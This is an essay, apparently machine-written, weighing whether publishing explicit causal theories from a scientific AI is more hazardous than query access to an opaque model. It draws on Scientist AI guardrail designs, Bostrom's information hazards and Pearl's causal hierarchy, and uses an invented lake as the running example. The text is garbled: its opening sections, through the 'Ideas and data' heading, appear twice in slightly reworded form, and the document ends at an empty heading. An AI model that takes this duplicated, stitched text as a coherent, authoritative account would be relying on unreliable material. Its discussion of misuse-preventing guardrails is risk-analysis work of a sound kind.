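# Whether explicit causal theories are more hazardous to release than answers from an opaque model

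## What is released in each case, and the two opposing claims

An explicit causal theory is a written account of which things cause which, and how strongly, that a person can read and apply without the model that found it. An opaque model is a trained system that gives answers, but nobody can tell what it bases them on. A laboratory with a powerful scientific AI may have both and must decide what to release. It can keep the model and publish the theories, or it can leave the theories unwritten and grant query access, which lets outsiders put questions to a model that stays on the laboratory's computers. Either choice spreads useful knowledge, some of which may reach people who want to do damage.

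One argument is that releasing an explicit theory is more dangerous than releasing an opaque model's answers, because anyone can apply the theory offline to as many cases as they like. The opposing argument is that the theory is safer, because people can read it and look for hazards before it is released, whereas they cannot see what an opaque model's answer is based on.

### A system that produces both theories and answers

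For most AI systems the choice hardly arises, because there is no theory to publish. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms their networks learn. They mention a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A network that predicts how a drug behaves in the body can contain much more that its developers do not understand.

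In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system in which the theories would be explicit. It has two parts. The first, a world model, takes in observations and generates causal theories that would explain them. Each theory gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold. This is then multiplied by a measure of how well the theory fits the data. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Ideally it would average the predictions of every theory by weight. Because that would take too much computation, a neural network approximates the result by amortised inference. The owner trains the network once, which takes a lot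 of computation, so that each later answer takes little.

One system thus yields two different products, theories and answers. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to look like human science, with short causal mechanisms in words or mathematics. They expect the answers to be harder to interpret, because an expert's quick judgement is often more precise than anything the expert can explain. They compare the inference machine to a physicist who knows the equations of flowing water but judges the splash by intuition. They write that the precise answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable" unless the user keeps asking the system for more detailed explanations.

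Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI mainly to prevent loss of control, in which AI agents pursue their own goals against human interests. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, but a user could still put it to harmful use, which is the danger at issue here. They concede in their 2025 paper that someone could exploit both the theory generation and the inference to design weapons or mass propaganda. They propose a guardrail that estimates the harm an answer could do and withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. They add that technical measures will not be enough without law and regulation.

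*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a version with different components. The central one is a Predictor, a network that estimates how probable one natural-language statement is, given others. An Explainer suggests further statements that would bear on the question, mostly about things nobody has observed. The Predictor estimates how probable each of these is, and the system averages over them to produce its final probability. It can then show the user the suggested statements along with that probability, much as a mathematician might attach a proof sketch to a claim.

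In this version, the Predictor also serves as the guardrail. It estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a designated harm, compared with releasing nothing. The comparison uses log-odds, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about the same as a rise from 10% to 18%, because both double the odds. If the rise reaches the threshold, the user gets no prediction.

The 2025 design has a component dedicated to writing theories and the 2026 design does not, which matters to anyone considering publication. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, the organisation building the system, describes the causal world model as implicit in the part that estimates probabilities. A second part, the generator, extracts the pieces relevant to the matter at hand and puts them into a form that can be inspected. A laboratory with such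 a system would have no finished theory on file. It would have to extract one piece by piece, and it could stop at any point.

LawZero says that access to the system "will need to be restricted and regulated". Fornasiere and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic about a public interface that would accept only factual questions and exclude questions about how a person or other agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's place. Another copy of the system would filter out questions likely to lead to serious harm. The formal safety argument of July 2026 covers only harm that arises from the Predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues put deliberate misuse by humans outside its scope, but note that they would not deploy the bare Predictor because people could misuse it. All of these restrictions act on questions and answers, so none of them would apply to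 a printed theory.

The idea of extracting knowledge from a model instead of using the model to perform tasks is older than Scientist AI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his own interpretation of what the interpretability researcher Chris Olah believed. Olah called it microscope AI. People train a network to predict a body of data, inspect what it has learned, and act on that insight themselves, so the network never acts. Hubinger relays Olah's example of Google Translate, from which most people want translations, while a microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge the program must contain to produce those translations.

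Olah doubted that microscopes could compete commercially with AI agents, and the tools are still immature. Sharkey and colleagues list extracting knowledge from models among their field's aims and say the field is still far from achieving most of them. Like Scientist AI, the microscope was proposed in response to the danger of AI agents. But a working microscope would produce explicit theories, so whoever builds one would have to decide whether to publish them.

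### The lake, and what it means to intervene

Bengio and colleagues define a causal model as a graph that breaks knowledge of a whole system into simple mechanisms, each of which ties one statement to its direct causes. For example, a theory of an invented lake might describe one year with twenty yes/no variables, such as whether fertiliser washed in during spring, whether the summer was hot, whether algae bloomed, whether the deep water ran short of oxygen, and whether the fish died. Each variable has at most three direct causes among the others. The causes of an algal bloom might be fertiliser, heat and a shortage of the tiny animals that graze on algae. The theory then gives the probability of a bloom for each of the eight combinations of those three causes. Twenty variables with up to eight probabilities each require at most 160 numbers, so the entire theory fits on a couple of pages.

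Unlike a table of statistics, a causal theory covers interventions. To intervene is to set a variable's value from outside rather than observe it. Suppose the wardens own an air pump and switch it on whenever oxygen is already falling. In the records, dead fish are more common when the pump is running, so a reader who had only the records might conclude that the pump does harm. A reader with the theory can work out what would happen if somebody switched the pump on regardless of the oxygen level. The reader removes the entry that makes the pump depend on falling oxygen, sets the pump to "on", leaves every other entry alone, works out the rest and finds that the fish do better. Bengio and colleagues write such questions with the notation do(·), here do(pump = on), and require that their Predictor learn to answer them when the variable being set is one of its own published predictions. Inference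 means working out what follows from a theory in a particular case, with or without an intervention.

A warden who reads those two pages to restore the lake learns that less fertiliser means fewer blooms, that fewer blooms leave more oxygen, and that fish need the oxygen. Someone with a grudge against the angling club could read the same entries and add fertiliser to kill the fish. An editor could not remove the information that helps the second reader without also removing the restoration plan, because both readers use the same entries.

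### Ideas and data

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the standard vocabulary for this sort of risk. It defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb. The idea alone may be enough for a well-prepared developer, because "the details can be figured out". A demonstration that something is possible can also help others by showing that the effort is worthwhile.

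I doubt that classifying theories as ideas and answers as data would satisfy anyone who tried it on real cases, and the lake example already shows why.

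## What is released in each case, and the two opposing claims

An explicit causal theory is a written account of which things cause which, and how strongly, that a person can read and apply without the model that found it. An opaque model is a trained system that gives answers on grounds nobody can read. A laboratory with a powerful scientific AI may own both and has to decide what to give outsiders. It can publish the theories and keep the model to itself, or it can leave the theories unwritten and grant query access, which lets outsiders put questions to a model that stays on the laboratory's computers. Either way, useful knowledge spreads, and some of it may reach people who want to do damage.

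One argument is that the theory is more dangerous to release, because anyone can apply it offline to as many cases as they like. The opposing argument is that the theory is safer, because people can read it and look for hazards before releasing it, whereas they cannot see the grounds for an opaque model's answer.

### A system that produces both theories and answers

Most AI systems come with no causal theory to publish, so the choice between releasing a theory and releasing only answers rarely arises. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms their networks learn. It mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used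 a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A network that predicts how a drug behaves in the body can contain much more that its developers do not understand.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, in which the causal theories would be explicit. The system has two parts. The first, a world model, takes in observations and proposes causal theories to explain them. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Ideally it would average the predictions of every theory by weight. That would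 take too much computation, so a neural network approximates the result by amortised inference, in which the owner uses a lot of computation to train the network once so that each later answer needs little.

The same system thus produces both theories and answers, and the two are very different. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to look like human science, with short causal mechanisms in words or mathematics. The precise answer to a particular question, they write, "will generally remain uninterpretable" unless the user keeps pressing the system for more detailed explanations. They compare the inference machine to a physicist who knows the equations of flowing water but in daily life relies on fast approximations that he may not be able to put into words.

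Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI mainly to prevent loss of control, in which AI agents pursue their own goals against human interests, rather than misuse. They want the system to have no goals, but they acknowledge that someone could still exploit both its theory generation and its inference to design weapons or mass propaganda. They propose a guardrail that estimates the harm an answer could do and withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. They add that technical measures will not be enough without law and regulation.

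*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a version with different parts. The central one is the Predictor, a network that estimates the probability of one natural-language statement given others. An Explainer suggests further statements that would bear on the question, often about things nobody has observed. The Predictor estimates how likely each of these is, and the system averages over them to produce its final estimate. It can then give the user the suggested statements along with that estimate, much as a mathematician might attach a proof sketch to a claim.

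The guardrail in this version is again the Predictor, which now estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a designated harm, compared with releasing nothing. The comparison uses log-odds, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about the same as a rise from 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds. If the rise reaches the threshold, the user gets no prediction.

The 2025 design has a component that writes theories, while in the 2026 design no component holds whole theories. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, the organisation building the system, describes the causal world model as implicit in the part that estimates probabilities. A generator extracts the pieces relevant to the matter at hand and puts them into a form that people can inspect. A laboratory with such a system would have no finished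 theory ready to publish. It would have to extract one piece by piece, and it could stop at any point.

LawZero says access to the system "will need to be restricted and regulated". Fornasiere and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic about a public interface in which users could ask only factual questions and could not ask how a person or other agent would behave (for instance, what an expert chemist would do in their place). Another copy of the system would filter out questions likely to lead to serious harm. The formal safety argument of July 2026 covers only harm that arises from the Predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues put deliberate misuse by humans outside its scope, but note that they would not deploy the bare Predictor because people could misuse it. All of these restrictions act on questions and answers, so none of them would apply to a printed theory.

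The idea of extracting knowledge from a model, instead of using the model to do tasks, is older than Scientist AI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his interpretation of what the interpretability researcher Chris Olah believed. Olah called it microscope AI. People train a network to predict some body of data, inspect what it has learned, and act on the insight, but the network never acts. Hubinger reports Olah's comparison with Google Translate, where most people want the translations, whereas a microscope would reveal all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program.

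Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents, and the tools are still immature. Sharkey and colleagues list extracting knowledge from models among their field's aims and say the field still has far to go on most of them. Microscopes, like Scientist AI, were proposed as an alternative to dangerous agents. But a working microscope would produce an explicit theory, so whoever builds one would have to decide whether to publish that theory.

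### The lake, and what it means to intervene

Bengio and colleagues define a causal model as a graph that breaks knowledge of a whole system into simple mechanisms, each of which ties one statement to its direct causes. For example, a theory of an invented lake might describe one year with twenty yes/no variables, such as whether fertiliser washed in during spring, whether the summer was hot, whether algae bloomed, whether the deep water ran short of oxygen and whether the fish died. Each variable has at most three direct causes among the others. The algal bloom might depend on fertiliser, heat and a shortage of the tiny animals that graze on algae, and the theory would then give the probability of a bloom for each of the eight combinations of those three. With at most eight probabilities per variable, the entire theory contains no more than 160 and fits on a couple of pages.

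A causal theory, unlike a table of statistics, covers interventions. To intervene is to set a variable's value from outside rather than just observe it. Suppose the wardens own an air pump and switch it on whenever oxygen is already falling. In the records, a running pump goes together with dead fish, so a reader who had only the records might conclude that the pump does harm. A reader with the theory can work out what would happen if somebody switched the pump on regardless of the oxygen level. This reader removes the entry that makes the pump depend on falling oxygen, sets the pump to "on", leaves every other entry alone, works out the rest, and finds that the fish do better. Bengio and colleagues write such questions with the notation do(·), here do(pump = on), and use it mainly to ask what would follow from releasing one of the Predictor's own answers. Inference means working out what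 follows from a theory in a particular case, with or without an intervention.

A warden who wants to restore the lake can learn from those two pages that less fertiliser means fewer blooms, that fewer blooms leave more oxygen, and that fish need the oxygen. Someone with a grudge against the angling club can read the same entries and add fertiliser to kill the fish. The pages have no separate passage about killing fish, so an editor could not remove the harmful information without also removing the restoration plan.

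### Ideas and data

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific data such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details, such as the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb. The idea alone may be enough for a sufficiently prepared developer, because "the details can be figured out". Even a demonstration that something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will try and succeed.

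Theories fit poorly into Bostrom's category of idea hazards, and answers fit poorly into his category of data hazards. The lake theory is as general as any idea, yet it contains up to 160 numbers. An answer is pure data when a user asks for a design and gets one. When a user asks whether some process would work and gets back "95%", the answer is closer to an idea hazard, because it indicates that the process is possible without giving details. Bostrom's terms therefore classify harms but do not determine which release is worse.

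Getting from a general theory to a particular harmful use takes computing, skill and time, and how much it takes depends on the reader. The prepared developer Bostrom describes needs little of these, while an amateur may never get there.

### Three differences, four releases

A laboratory that publishes a theory instead of granting query access changes generality, readability and control all at once. Generality is how many different questions the released item lets its holder answer. Readability is how far a competent person can see from the item itself what it says and why. Control differs because the owner of a model can refuse a question, limit how many a user asks, or close the service, but can't restrict a published theory in these ways. Anyone who finds that theories are more dangerous than answers still has to find out which of these three changes is responsible, because a laboratory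 could make one without the others.

People in this dispute tend to leave out two other kinds of release. A laboratory can release a network's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can run the network on their own machines. It can also release an answer with its reasoning, as the Explainer allows.

| Release | Generality | Readability | Owner's control afterwards | On the lake |
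|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published theory | General | Readable | None | The two pages of entries |
| Released weights | General | Unreadable | None | A network that anyone can run and question about the lake |
| Answer with its reasoning | Specific | Readable | Can refuse further answers | "70% chance that the fish return if farms halve their fertiliser, because blooms use up the oxygen" |
| Bare answer | Specific | Unreadable | Can refuse further answers | "70%" |

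"Unreadable" here means that nobody can tell from a figure such as "70%" why it is not 40%, or what else would happen to the lake if the farms complied.

The debate usually compares the top row with the bottom row, which differ in every column, but other pairs are more instructive. A published theory and released weights are both general, and neither can be recalled, so they differ mainly in readability. Released weights and query access to the same network differ only in control. If query access had no limits or refusals, a patient user could get nearly everything from it that the weights would give, one answer at a time.

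### How much harm a release adds

Comparing such unlike things takes a common measure, and the sensible one is harm beyond what people could already do with public knowledge. For each harmful consequence c, multiply three quantities: the chance o that someone who would use it obtains it, the chance u that this person then carries it out, and the damage d if they do. Do this for the world with the release r and for the world without it (marked 0), subtract, and sum over consequences:

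added harm of r = Σ over c of [ o_r(c) × u_r(c) × d_r(c) − o_0(c) × u_0(c) × d_0(c) ]

Two possible consequences for the lake, with invented figures, illustrate how much expected damage the theory adds. Using public sources, a person with a grudge has a 60% chance of finding out how to kill the fish, and the theory raises this to 90%. The chance of going through with it is 2% and the damage is £1 million, so the theory adds 0.3 × 0.02 × £1 million, or £6,000. The same person has a 1% chance today of finding a slower, less obvious way to ruin the lake for good, and the theory raises this to 31%. The chance of going through with it is again 2%, but the damage is £5 million, so the theory adds £30,000. Most of the £36,000 total comes from the consequence that hardly anyone knew about.

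A single bare answer about the fish might raise 60% to 70% and add £2,000. But nobody grants query access for a single question, and eighteen answers of that size, spread over different consequences, would match the theory. Bengio and colleagues face the same problem with their guardrail, which also measures harm against withholding. They treat the safety of a whole series of releases as a separate assumption to check, because releases that are each acceptable could add up to a larger effect. The fair comparison is therefore between a theory and all the answers users would collect over the same years.

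Repeating public facts can still add to the hazard, even though the formula subtracts what is already public. Bostrom describes an attention hazard, in which merely pointing to a potent possibility raises the risk even though the facts are in the open literature, because it narrows an adversary's vast search. This raises o in the formula. A release can also lower the sum. If the wardens learn from the theory which drain to watch, d falls for an attack that was already possible before the release.

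### The two claims

The 2025 proposal can be used to support both sides. Bengio and colleagues argue that describing how the world works is much simpler than answering questions about it, which suggests that someone who has a theory still has to do most of the work of answering questions. They also expect theories to be readable, which would give a reviewer (a person or system that examines an item for hazards before its release) something to check.

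If a harmful consequence takes little work to derive, the reviewer can find it before release, but a malicious reader can find it later if the reviewer misses it. If it takes a lot of work, the malicious reader may give up, but the reviewer may miss it too. The reviewer must find every serious hazard, while the malicious reader needs only one, but the reviewer goes first and can use the laboratory's computers and the model itself.

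The claim that the theory is the greater hazard needs these premises:

1. A published theory is general enough that its holder can work out consequences the laboratory never considered, serious harms among them.
2. For some of those harms, the derivation cost is within the means of people who would carry them out.
3. The holder works offline, where nobody sees the questions or refuses them, and the laboratory cannot take the theory back.
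4. Under query access the owner does keep control, and uses it well enough that the answers people collect over time do not add up to the same harms.
5. Hence the theory adds more harm than the answers.

The claim that the theory is the safer release needs these:

1. A competent reviewer can see from a theory what it asserts and why.
2. From there, with work that the reviewer can afford, the reviewer can find the serious harms that follow.
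3. The laboratory acts on what the reviewer finds and holds back the theory or its hazardous part, and readers cannot rebuild the missing part from the rest.
4. An opaque answer shows nothing of its grounds, so reviewers and guardrails let through harmful answers whose hazards they would have caught in a readable theory.
5. Hence the theories that pass review add less harm than the answers that pass theirs.

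## How much a causal theory lets its holder work out

The first premise of the claim that causal theories are more hazardous to release is that their holders can work out unforeseen consequences, including serious harms. It is close to a mathematical fact that holders can work out such consequences, but whether these include serious harms depends on the theory's subject and can't be established from its generality alone.

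### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns what people observe, such as how often fish die in years when a lake's air pump is running. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that someone observes x. Intervention concerns what happens when people act, such as how often the fish would die if someone switched the pump on regardless of the oxygen level. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether fish that died last year with the pump off would have lived with it on. Pearl writes this as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened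 under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse does not hold. The wardens' records cannot show what switching on the pump would do, and no experiment can answer the counterfactual question, because nobody can repeat last year under different conditions.

Confusing the levels can lead to disastrous advice. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented drug for an invented disease to which a quarter of people are naturally resistant. With the drug, everyone who is resistant survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people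 have high blood pressure. The drug therefore looks effective in the records, where 74% of those who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% of people would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did.

Someone who knows the mechanisms can calculate all four figures. They can also answer the counterfactual question, finding that about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that information from one level almost never settles questions at a higher one. But scientists who have the full mechanisms, as they may in Newtonian physics or molecular biology, can "read off" any causal information by calculation or simulation.

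The lake theory is somewhat less powerful, because it contains only probabilities. *Causal programming* (2018) explains that probabilities and a complete diagram of causes are enough to answer questions about interventions, but counterfactuals generally require the exact rule by which each variable responds to its causes and to background factors. Suppose the fish die in half of all years whether the pump is on or off. Either a disease kills them and the pump does nothing, or the pump saves them in half of the years and kills them in the other half. If a warden lost the fish with the pump off, turning it on would have saved them only in the second case, but the theory's 160 numbers are the same in both. This limit gives little protection against misuse, because someone planning harm mostly wants to know what an action will do, and the theory covers that.

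### Explanations and what-if questions

The philosopher Jim Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that answering questions of the form "what if things had been different?" is what makes something an explanation in the first place. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. A textbook treats the wire as a row of tiny charges, applies Coulomb's law to each, and adds up the results:

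E = (1/2πε₀)(λ/r)

Here E is the field strength, λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. A reader can see that doubling the charge doubles the field and doubling the distance halves it. The reader can use the same method to work out the field of a coiled wire, or of a charged sphere, where doubling the distance cuts the field to a quarter. The derivation also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Someone who knew only the field strength at one point could work out none of this.

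An answer that names a cause can still fall far short of a theory, because even a true causal statement may answer very few what-if questions. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, point out that "the charge on the wire caused this field" tells us only what would have happened without that charge, not how the field would have changed with slightly more or less of it.

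Hitchcock and Woodward also separate two easily confused kinds of generality. Scope is the number of different things a statement applies to, and the range of interventions is the variety of changes under which it still holds. The statement that the faint microwave radiation left over from the big bang is about three degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe has enormous scope, but nobody can use it to work out what would happen if they changed something. A theory of a nerve circuit found in one species of snail has less scope than a theory of a circuit that snails share with people, but it may hold under just as many interventions.

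If misused, a lake theory that applied to more lakes would put more of them at risk, and one that held under more interventions would give someone more ways to harm each lake.

### Counting the interventions

The lake theory's 160 numbers cover 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 possibilities, because an intervention can leave each of the 20 variables alone, set it to yes or set it to no. This count includes the case in which nobody intervenes. A published list of 1,000 answers would cover about one in 3.5 million of these possibilities. Adding a twenty-first variable would take at most eight more numbers and would triple the number of possibilities.

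The number of questions is larger still, because people can combine interventions with observations. Someone asking about the fish can treat each of the other 19 variables in five ways: ignore it, observe a yes, observe a no, set it to yes, or set it to no. That makes 5^19 combinations, or about 19 trillion questions about the fish alone.

These figures greatly overstate how much a reader learns. Two-thirds of the 3.5 billion interventions set the fish variable itself, so their outcome for the fish is already specified. About 1.16 billion remain. If the fish variable has three direct causes, some 344 million of these set all three. Once the direct causes are fixed, nothing further back affects the fish, so these interventions share eight answers, all of which the theory already states.

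Most of the interventions are also impractical. The average one sets about thirteen variables at once, and a saboteur can't control some of them, such as the weather. Only 800 interventions set one or two variables, so a list of 1,000 answers about the fish could include all of those and 200 others. For a small system and a person with limited means, a well-chosen list is nearly as useful as the theory.

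But the share of possible interventions that a list can cover falls quickly as the system grows. With 1,000 variables and still no more than three direct causes each, the theory would contain at most 8,000 numbers, while there would be 2 million possible interventions on one or two variables. A list of 1,000 answers would cover one in 2,000 of these, and its compiler would have to guess which ones people would need. Someone with the theory can work out each answer when it is needed, although this may take a lot of computing.

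### Repair and adaptation

A theory also often lets its holder see why a method failed and adjust it when conditions change, an advantage the count leaves out.

Suppose fertiliser harms the fish only by causing algal blooms. It raises the chance of a bloom by 50 percentage points, and a bloom raises the chance that the fish die by 40 points. In the simplest case the total effect is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 points. A list of answers would give only this total. Then a new species of mussel arrives and filters out much of the algae, so that fertiliser raises the chance of a bloom by only 10 points. A reader with the theory can measure this change and recalculate the total as 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 points. A reader who has only the list can't correct the 20, even if they know about the mussels, because they can't work out the size of each step from the total. Every other answer on the list that involves blooms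 may be wrong as well.

Woodward makes this point with two sets of equations that can fit the same data equally well. The first describes separate mechanisms, and the second describes only total effects. If a single mechanism changes, one number changes in the first set, but several change in the second, because each number there combines the effects of more than one mechanism. A system that people can describe by its separate mechanisms behaves, in his words, "like a machine, with independently changeable parts".

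Finding out which part to replace also takes a theory. Suppose the list gives the fish an 80% chance of surviving if the pump runs throughout July. The wardens run the pump and the fish die. They may have been unlucky, or something may have gone wrong, and with only the list they can't tell which. With the theory, they know that the pump works by putting oxygen in the deep water, so they measure the oxygen. If it is low, they need a bigger pump, but if it is normal, something else killed the fish.

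A saboteur whose first attempt failed could go through the same steps to find the fault. This may matter more than the billions of extra interventions, because a harmful project with many stages will probably go wrong at one of them, and a person who can't find out why may give up. Someone with query access to an opaque model could describe the failure and ask again, but only if the model's owner allows it.

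Conditions can also change because the user goes somewhere else. Galileo's law of free fall gives the height of a drop in metres as 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds, so an object takes about two seconds to fall 20 metres. The law gives the wrong time on Mars, but Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so a reader can put in the figures for Mars and get about 3.3 seconds. Newton's laws let the reader vary something that is fixed in Galileo's, which Hitchcock and Woodward regard as perhaps the most fundamental way one explanation can be deeper than another. Pearl similarly argues that a machine learning system trained in one environment can't be expected to do well in another unless someone identifies what has changed, which requires a causal model.

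Economic history offers some support on a much larger scale. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), announcing that year's economics prize, credits the historian Joel Mokyr with showing that innovations keep building on one another only if people both know that something works and have a scientific explanation of why. Before the industrial revolution they often lacked the explanations, and growth always levelled off. This evidence concerns whole economies over centuries, however, and a single malicious person does not need sustained growth. Econlib also recounts that James Hargreaves developed the spinning jenny, one of the great machines of the period, by tinkering, without any broader scientific principles. Someone with a working recipe can do a great deal without knowing why it works, as long as conditions stay the same.

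### Why generality is not the same as hazard

An infinite set of consequences need not include a harmful one. For example, anyone can use Newton's laws to work out where a ball will land if it is thrown at 10 metres per second, or 10.1, or 10.01, and so on forever, without endangering anybody.

Newton's laws have harmful consequences, since gunners use them to aim. But the laws have been in textbooks for centuries, so publishing them again would add practically nothing to what a gunner can find out. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, makes the same distinction in its summary of advice on information hazards. It recommends first asking how potent a piece of information is, meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. Newtonian mechanics is about as potent as information gets. If information is very potent, Nonlinear recommends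 asking how rare it is, meaning whether other people already have it or soon will, and Newtonian mechanics is not at all rare by that measure.

The physics of 1939 shows the opposite combination, an extremely narrow finding from which much could be worked out. That spring, physicists in Paris and New York reported that a uranium nucleus releases further neutrons when it splits, a finding that some physicists had wanted to keep secret. Since a neutron can split a nucleus, the process might sustain itself. If the neutrons from each split go on to split 1.1 further nuclei on average, a single split leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth round. If the average is 0.9, the reaction dies out. A bomb would be possible only if that average could be made to exceed 1, and the finding made this much more plausible.

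The danger of a narrow finding can depend on the general knowledge its readers already have. The neutron result was alarming only to readers who knew a good deal of nuclear physics, and that knowledge was public. Nonlinear's summary lists information "several inferential distances out" among possible hazards, as well as information that becomes dangerous only after later advances. A general theory published today could likewise make a harmless measurement in an old journal dangerous. A laboratory would have to consider a finding or a theory together with everything else its readers can look up, which makes it harder to be confident that either is safe.

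People also need particulars to apply general laws. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whom Hitchcock and Woodward quote, described an explanation as a derivation from laws together with "particular circumstances". Someone using Coulomb's law to calculate the field near a wire needs the charge and the distance, and a gunner using Newton's laws needs the speed of the shell, the angle of the barrel and the wind. The lake theory already includes many particulars, which is partly why it is useful, but it describes only one lake. Someone who wanted to target a different lake would have to check how far the entries apply there.

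The particulars matter most at the extremes, where someone who wants to do damage is likely to operate. Woodward notes that an equation relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser may hold for modest amounts of both and fail for large ones. The lake theory has the same weakness, but its yes/no variables hide it. "Fertiliser washed in" means ordinary run-off from farms, and a reader who takes it to include a tanker emptied into the water is applying the theory outside the conditions in which it was tested. The theory will therefore give false answers for some of the 3.5 billion interventions.

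A more general theory is not always more accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argues that physicists can't apply fundamental laws to a particular system without idealising and approximating, and that the result often describes the system less well than a rule based directly on measurements. So a person who wants to do one specific thing may be better off with an answer based on measurements than with a deep theory. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to favour theories that hold only within a domain when a more general theory would take too much computing to apply, as chemists use approximations where the equations of quantum physics would be unmanageable. The theories a laboratory could publish from such an AI would then often be less general than fundamental physics but much closer to practical use, both beneficial and harmful.

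The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A published theory lets its holder answer many more questions than a list does, and keep answering them when conditions change, but the danger depends on which answers are both harmful and new. If one in a billion of the lake's interventions is harmful, practical and unknown to the people who would use it, the theory adds three or four such answers, but if none is, it adds no harm, however many interventions there are. The neutron finding added perhaps one such answer, that an atomic bomb was possible.

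## What it costs to get from a theory to a usable hazard

A theory that covers billions of interventions is dangerous only if somebody can work out which ones are harmful. The second premise of the claim that theories are the greater hazard is that some people who would do harm have the means to do this. They need computing power to calculate what the theory implies, skill to know what to calculate, and time to turn the result into something that works. The work can take anywhere from half a minute on a laptop to several years for thousands of people.

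### How the calculation grows

The most direct way to get an answer from the lake theory is to go through every possible state of the lake. Twenty yes/no variables make 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. The probability of each state is the product of twenty figures, one for each variable, and the chance that the fish die is the sum of the probabilities of all the states in which they die. That takes at most about 20 million multiplications, which a laptop doing a billion a second would finish in a fiftieth of a second.

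A theory with 200 variables would be only ten times as long, with at most 1,600 numbers, but it would have 2^200 states, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A computer that checked a billion billion states every second would need nearly four trillion trillion times the age of the universe to check them all.

A much quicker method often works. Suppose the chance of a bloom is 30%, and the deep water runs short of oxygen 80% of the time after a bloom and 10% of the time without one. The chance of a shortage is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, and the reader can use that number to work out the chances for the fish without considering blooms again. If 200 variables formed a single chain like this, the reader would need about 800 small calculations instead of going through all 10^60 states.

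Real theories are rarely chains, and no known shortcut works for all of them. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in networks of this kind is NP-hard. This means that a method that was always fast would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody has found any, although nobody has proved that none exist. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network, but that some classes of network are easier.

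One of these puzzles shows why a short theory can be hard to use. It has many switches and many rules, each of which forbids one of the eight combinations of three switches, and the player has to find a setting that breaks no rule. A causal theory of the puzzle has a variable for each switch, which is on half the time, and a variable for each rule, whose direct causes are its three switches. It also has a chain of variables that record whether all the rules so far hold. The last variable in the chain has a probability above zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always calculate that probability could solve the puzzle. No variable in this theory has more than three direct causes, so the limit that keeps the lake theory short doesn't guarantee that a larger theory of the same form will be easy to use.

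### Forwards is easier than backwards

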